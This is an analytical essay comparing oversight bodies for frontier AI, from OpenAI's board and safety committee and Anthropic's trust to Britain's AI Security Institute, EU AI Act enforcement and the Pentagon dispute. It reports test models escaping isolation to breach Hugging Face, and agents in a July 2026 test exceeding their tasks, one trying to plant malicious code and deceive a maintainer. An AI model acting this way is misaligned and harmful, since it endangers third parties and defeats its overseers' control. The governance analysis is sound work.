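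OpenAI's investors could not vote to reverse Altman's dismissal. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave unless the directors resigned. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

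The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the staff stay. A government that seized a laboratory would have the same difficulty. The directors also weakened their position by acting without a public explanation or an agreed successor, so a better-prepared board might have held out for longer. It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concern about OpenAI's products. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

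### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made Altman a member, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's managers had to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee and the full board could together delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

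At that point the committee's authority came from the board, which could have revoked it. That authority gained a firmer basis because OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. The non-profit was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states have a duty to protect charitable assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

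The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a statement that she did not object, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, signed a memorandum of understanding. Between them they obtained these terms:

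- The company must have the same mission as the non-profit, and no other.
- When its directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only that mission. They must leave shareholders' profits out of account, which an ordinary public benefit corporation need not do.
- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the non-profit. It can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
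- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI must remain in California and continue its work on reducing risks to teenagers and other users.

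The fourth term lets the committee block the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own rules. But when the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A member who voted to halt a release would then have to attend the company's board meetings and discuss the lost revenue. The requirement for two separate directors reduces this overlap only slightly.

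The term also specifies that the committee can halt a release, but some of the danger arises before release. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding the models from customers would not have prevented the breach, though the committee's general authority to require precautions may extend to tests like these.

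In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and permissions of its tasks. The committee existed for decisions like this, but CBS News attributes this one to the company and does not mention the committee. OpenAI also paused parts of its training in August and September, and it announced those pauses as company decisions too.

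The committee therefore has no documented part in either the pauses or the shelving. It may have pressed for them in private, or managers may have acted first because they expected it to object. OpenAI does not publish the committee's minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works quietly or has little to do.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and made their company a public benefit corporation from the start. That form lets directors consider the public's interests, but shareholders normally still elect the directors and can replace those who give these interests too much weight. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the company responded by adding a trust that holds a special class of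 shares.

These Class T shares pay no dividends and have no vote on ordinary company business. They let the trust elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic arranged for the number of these directors to grow as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees, rather than shareholders or representatives of the public, choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

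The trust began in 2023 with five members. Two of them had worked closely on the dangers of advanced AI: Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Both had left by the spring of 2024. Later appointments included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Some months before the company's stock-market listing, Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three trustees: Fontaine, Bernanke and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the loss of human control over AI less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book on that danger.

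The shortage of technical knowledge matters less if the trustees only choose directors, because the directors can hire experts. But trustees can't tell whether a director is asking the right questions about a model without some idea of what those questions are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thezvi judges that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

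The trust was also slow to use its main power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the company's charter normally allowed the chief executive to break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months because it had not filled a seat. Outsiders also could not be certain which directors the trust had appointed, and loops had to work out by elimination that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, was one of them.

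The charter also requires Anthropic to tell the trust before it takes certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This matters for custody because it could warn the trustees before a model's weights left the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. loops presumes the trust would have to do this through its directors, who would need to win a vote.

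### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case an untried design went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* put the opposite case: since the company had not published the details, it had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. <br>

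The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* rightly argued that the size of that majority was crucial. The trustees must keep a handful of large investors content if those investors can reach it by themselves, but are fairly safe if nearly all investors must agree.

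### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

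Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, confirms that the trust kept its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven seats. The main change was a new Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders formed. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, so people who bought shares on the exchange cannot outvote the founders' company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

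NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trustees could not themselves dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, if they came to believe he was releasing models recklessly. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect to do it, or replace them with people who would. Those four could then outvote the other three directors. The founders' 50.1 per cent could not prevent this, because it does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

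On thezvi's reading, however, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on a few special matters. Each employee's voting power is almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a board decision, whereas Anthropic's staff now have a formal vote in some such disputes. That may be sensible, since employees know the models and can leave anyway, but it means the trust is weakest when the founders and employees agree with each other and disagree with the trustees.

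The listing also protected the company from outside investors, who might otherwise have pressed it to release models sooner. But it did not make the managers more independent of one another. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement for an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis.

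The founders' share will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so replacing most of it would normally take at least two annual elections. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but adds that this should happen well after Anthropic's own expected date for the "singularity", a runaway acceleration in AI progress.

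### The three bodies compared

Google's council, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust all have well-qualified members, so the first of the six questions is less informative than the other five.

| Question | Google's council | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits, and who picks them? | Eight outsiders; Google | Directors of the non-profit; its board | Up to five trustees; the existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
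| What gives it power? | A company announcement | The board, and terms agreed with two attorneys general | The company's charter and a trust agreement |
| What can it see? | Whatever Google chose to show it | Safety briefings; the chair may attend the company's board meetings | Notice of certain major steps; otherwise what its directors learn |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | The release of a model | Nothing directly; it can replace most of the board |
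| Who can overrule or dismiss it? | Google | The non-profit's board, within the agreed terms | Founders and employees acting together, on thezvi's reading |
| To whom does it answer? | Google | The non-profit's board; the attorneys general for the agreed terms | No outside body in the ordinary course |

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer and has continuing access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei proposed the idea for the whole industry in an essay on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal testing, which reviewers don't see if they receive only the finished model. In the Hugging Face case, someone with access to the test environment might have noticed the breach while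 it was happening.

There is little public evidence that either company has carried out its pledge. thezvi takes the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to admit the evaluators but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. The value of the pledges will depend on terms that a promise of access does not settle. If a company pays its evaluators, approves their reports and can dismiss them, they are only advisers. The company would give up more control if the evaluators could publish without its permission and if it had to explain any decision to remove them.

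Even then, the evaluators would have no power to order a stop. They could tell a board committee, the government or the public what they had seen, but somebody else would have to act. Two later measures would give companies less choice about outside scrutiny. The Accord, a voluntary commitment that six US technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September, provides for board committees and external auditors. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require embedded government evaluators.

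### Whether companies can rewrite their own checks

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote one of its best-known commitments, dropping the unconditional promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change to *TIME* by saying it made no sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, but warned that many other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

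Kaplan's argument may be correct, but it also shows how little a voluntary policy binds a company once following it becomes expensive. Under earlier versions, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, which could not veto them.

A charter is harder to change than a policy, and an agreement with an attorney general is harder still. The best evidence is OpenAI's 2024 plan, which would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. OpenAI had strong financial reasons to end that control, but it gave up that part of the plan after talks with two state attorneys general who could have sued. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same power over it. Its listing makes changes to its charter somewhat more visible, because a public company must disclose them.

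Enforcement is weaker than it looks, though. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. In a listed company, holders of $2 million in shares can bring such a case, so Anthropic's listing greatly increased the number of people who could sue. Most of them will be investors, who are more likely to complain about low earnings than about excessive risk. Attorneys general can also agree to new terms. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the 2025 agreement so that it could sell its shares at a better price.

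Legal protection can make a check hard to remove, but using it may still be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The directors could therefore halt a release for some months without bankrupting the company. A halt of several years could bankrupt it, because the payments would continue without the revenue meant to cover them.

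## Expert public bodies in Britain and the European Union

A company cannot dissolve a public oversight body the way Google dissolved its ethics council. But a public body may lack the knowledge to judge a frontier model or the legal power to act on its judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers and demand that they withdraw a model from the European market. It did not appoint a panel of outside expert advisers until June 2026, two months before it gained those powers.

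### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and hired researchers from universities and AI companies, because very few civil servants had worked on a frontier model. In November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress its focus on crime and national security.

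AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing body CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget. That would put AISI's at about $80 million. Anthropic raised more than a thousand times as much when it listed its shares, so AISI has to compete for staff with employers that can pay far more.

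### Access by agreement

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Nobody could enforce the agreement, and within months members of Parliament heard suggestions that some companies were not keeping to it. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

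Ministers have preferred discretion about AISI's testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which republishes parliamentary answers. Discretion may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also lets a company refuse AISI access without the public finding out, so a refusal does little harm to its reputation.

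Companies have reasons to let AISI test their models. The testing is free, and AISI's staff can draw on the knowledge of Britain's security agencies. AISI reports weaknesses to the developer and suggests fixes. In February 2026 a government minister in the House of Lords said that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had dealt with a large number of these weaknesses before release, but she did not say how many they had left unaddressed.

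The developer is therefore the first to learn of a problem and the only one that can fix it. Ministers receive the evidence too, because AISI's role is to inform government decisions, according to an answer Narayan gave in April (Parallel Parliament). The public sees what AISI chooses to publish, often after the company has announced the model.

### A test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings on the model's hacking ability soon afterwards in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of test AISI used was the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns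 AI Safety Institute*.

The second test, "The Last Ones", was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network and divided the task of taking it over completely into 32 steps, which it estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

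Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate, so the test shows that a takeover is possible but gives only a rough idea of how often to expect one. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it. Performance was still rising when the token budget ran out, so an attacker with more money might do better.

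The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off an alarm. Quinn, a technology journalist, pointed out that AISI therefore could not determine whether Mythos Preview could seriously threaten a well-defended system. A government that wanted to restrict the model would have needed to know this.

The results were also soon out of date. About a month later, a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. The following February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI did not know whether this was a lasting change in pace or a single jump.

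Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the general public and give it to selected organisations. AISI's findings supported that caution. If Anthropic had wanted to sell the model to everyone, AISI could have published the same findings but not prevented the sale.

### The July 2026 incident

To find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, testers have to remove some of the safeguards ordinary users encounter. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models open internet access so they could download tools.

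In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that several cases had come close to causing it.

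AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unauthorised action, but that proportion is a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the instructions so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. But in other runs, an agent had everything it needed and still went beyond its task.

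AISI handled the discovery well. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and it admitted it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

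Almost everything the public knows about the incident comes from AISI. No regulator was responsible for inspecting its laboratory, so AISI investigated itself and then arranged for METR, the non-profit evaluator, to conduct an outside review. AISI and METR were still negotiating the scope of that review when AISI published its account. This put AISI in much the same position as a company that hires its own auditor. Its candour about its errors is to its credit, but a less candid director could have disclosed much less.

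Parliament is supposed to provide a further check, but on 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the meeting it requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

### What the Commons committee recommended

The same MPs, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety, on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents. The MPs praise AISI's expertise but note that it "is not a regulator". They identify ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, three of which directly affect what an expert body can see and stop.

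The first is access. Because developers cooperate voluntarily, AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about an accident. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access. Developers would also have to submit a system for reassessment after a material change in its abilities, its safeguards or the way people use it. Changes made after launch, such as connecting a model to new tools, can make the original test results obsolete.

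An evaluator may have access to a model but no say over the company's conclusions about it. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. Under the committee's proposal, developers would have to back up their safety claims and a public authority could require an independent check.

The third gap is the power to stop the development or use of an AI system. The committee recommends that an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament create a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. These powers are much wider than those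 of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose clearest power is to halt a release.

Under the MPs' proposal, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, since voters can remove them. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had also proposed keeping testing apart from regulation, by making AISI independent of its department but not a regulator. There is a good case for this separation, because a company will show its weak points more readily to a laboratory that cannot fine it. However, once a regulator can act on AISI's evidence, companies may become guarded with AISI too, and a legal right of access would then matter much more than it does now.

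The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could hardly pause a training run in Texas or do much about a Chinese open-weight model that people in Britain had already downloaded. It would have more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If Parliament gives the regulator power over high-risk testing, it will also have to decide whether that includes AISI's own tests, which would be hard to exempt after July 2026.

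Other parliamentarians had reached similar conclusions. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses, called for a single statutory body to oversee AI. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee found that British regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block its release if the risk is unacceptable. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter sent the same month, the Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

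### The government's position

Soon after taking office in 2024, the Labour government agreed that the companies developing the most powerful models needed binding rules and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 it had not passed legislation to do either.

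Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about the subject well before that deadline, on 30 November, to a committee of the chairs of other committees. He read aloud from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI stressed it was highly uncertain but believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

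Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, though, companies can decline both his request for transparency and his offer of AISI's help with evaluations, which are set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

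The letter shows what an expert body without legal powers can achieve when a head of government listens. The public did not see the American advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb until the 1970s, while AISI's warning reached Parliament within days. But Burnham, not AISI's staff, decided to read the letter out and have AISI asked to publish it, and another prime minister could have kept it secret.

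### The four European bodies

The EU began with legislation, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024. The Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious, large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

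Four bodies help to apply these rules:

- The AI Office (Article 64) is a department of the European Commission. Its officials supervise the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission takes the binding decisions.
- The AI Board (Articles 65 and 66) has one representative from each member state. It coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission.
- The advisory forum (Article 67) brings in industry, civil society and academia.
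- The scientific panel (Article 68) consists of up to 60 independent experts, who advise on dangerous models and can warn the AI Office about them.

The forum and the panel both advise, but the Commission keeps the people who will bear the costs of a decision apart from those who judge the danger. A company that sells AI has a legitimate interest in how the rules work and may speak for that interest in the forum. Panel members are supposed to have no such interest.

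### How the Commission chose the panel

The implementing regulation for the panel (EUR-Lex) requires the Commission to select members through a public call, using objective criteria. The Commission issued the call in June 2025 in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and announced the members it had chosen almost a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

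Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. During their term they may not be employees or contractors of a company that supplies such models, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission allowed at most three people from any one country. When two candidates were equally qualified, it preferred the one whose gender had fewer members.

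Most of the 60 work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known people warning of its dangers, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on global risks, as chair. The list suggests that a public body can find people with recent experience of frontier companies without taking current employees, although the rules cannot stop members from hoping to work there later. Renewable terms carry a different risk, because members who want a second term need the Commission's approval.

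The panel's members also serve part-time, alongside other jobs. They can advise the AI Office but cannot replace a permanent staff of engineers who test models every week, like the one AISI has had since 2023.

### From a qualified alert to a fine

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel is concerned. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists adopting these alerts among the panel's main contributions to enforcement.

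Suppose the company that made Heron, the imaginary model that breaks into corporate networks, sells access to it in Europe. Panel members learn of several break-ins that appear to involve Heron, and the panel sends an alert. The AI Office informs the AI Board and decides whether to pursue the matter, since Article 90 allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to.

If the Commission goes ahead, it can use Article 91 to demand Heron's technical documents, its safety-test results and any other information it needs to check that the company is obeying the law. The AI Office may hold talks with the company first. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its own work, which partly makes up for its inability to question companies directly.

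If the documents are insufficient to judge whether Heron complies, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board. The Office can also evaluate it to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through the connection that business customers use or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. AISI gets comparable access only when a developer agrees.

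Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the company to restrict Heron's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also require the company to comply with its duties and, if the evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, to put safeguards in place. If the company offers adequate safeguards during talks, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

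The law calls these demands requests, but Article 101 allows fines for companies that don't comply. A company that breaks its duties, withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The company has a right to a hearing before it is fined and can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU.

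The Commission does not have to follow this order. It can open a case without an alert, and it can fine a company for refusing to hand over documents even if no one has evaluated the model. But it would probably want to complete most of these stages before a contested withdrawal, since a court may later examine its evidence. The process could easily take months. If AI cyber capabilities double in less than five months, Heron's maker might have replaced the model by the time the Commission reached a decision.

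The powers also have limits that more speed would not remove. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the EU system is closer to supervision than to licensing. The act applies mainly to models on the European market, so a model that a company in California uses only for its own research would largely fall outside it.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. That summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, gave it an early reason to pay attention. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on cases where developers had lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement.

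The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions that meeting but no qualified alert. Members have signed declarations of confidentiality, so an alert or a request for information might not become public straight away. The special meeting shows that the panel can turn to new dangers within weeks. The real test of the Commission's powers would be whether it withdrew a popular model against its developer's wishes, and the meeting is much weaker evidence that it would.

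### The six questions

AISI often gets early, detailed access to models, but only with the developer's consent. The European Commission does not need that consent, but it has much less experience of testing models.

| Question | UK AISI | EU AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits, and who picks them? | Government staff, many from universities and AI companies | Commission officials; up to 60 outside experts, whom the Commission picks after an open call |
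| What gives it power? | Agreements with developers; no statute | The AI Act |
| What can it see? | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release and without filters | Documents, models and source code, if the Commission demands them |
| What can it stop? | Only its own tests | The supply of a model in the EU, by decision of the Commission |
| Who can overrule or dismiss it? | Ministers; a developer can also refuse access | The Commission can disregard an alert; the EU's courts can overturn its decisions |
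| To whom does it answer? | Ministers, who answer to Parliament | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament |

On the fifth question, both arrangements resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate an industry. The AI Office supervises developers, but it has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of publicly supported innovation centres. The European Commission decides whether to act on the panel's warnings, and it also wants European businesses to adopt AI faster. British ministers rely on AISI to tell them what is wrong with AI companies' models, but they also want those companies to invest in Britain. The Commons committee's separate regulator would ease this conflict only if ministers could not dismiss its head for an unwelcome decision.

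## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: orders under existing law

The United States government issued orders against Anthropic twice in 2026, under laws that Congress had written to address other dangers. By contrast, Britain's institute has to ask for access to a model, and the European Commission needed a new law before it could compel developers to do anything. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted two new models so tightly that Anthropic switched them off worldwide. No independent body examined the evidence before either order took effect, so any review had to come from the courts afterwards.

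### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon evidently accepted these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

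That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons alone and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to deal with. The weapons argument is partly an engineering judgement, on which a model's maker has some authority. The surveillance argument is in effect that the law should forbid more than it does, and a company has no better standing on that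 question than any other citizen.

The Pentagon argues that legislators and courts decide what is lawful, that an elected president commands the armed forces, and that a supplier with a veto over lawful operations would have a power no voter gave it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he did not accept that this obliged him to sell a product for work he thought it unfit to do. A supplier can state its product's limits without choosing military missions, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it specifies how much weight the wings can bear.

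### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Rita Lin, the federal judge who later heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, while applying the label meant treating it as a threat.

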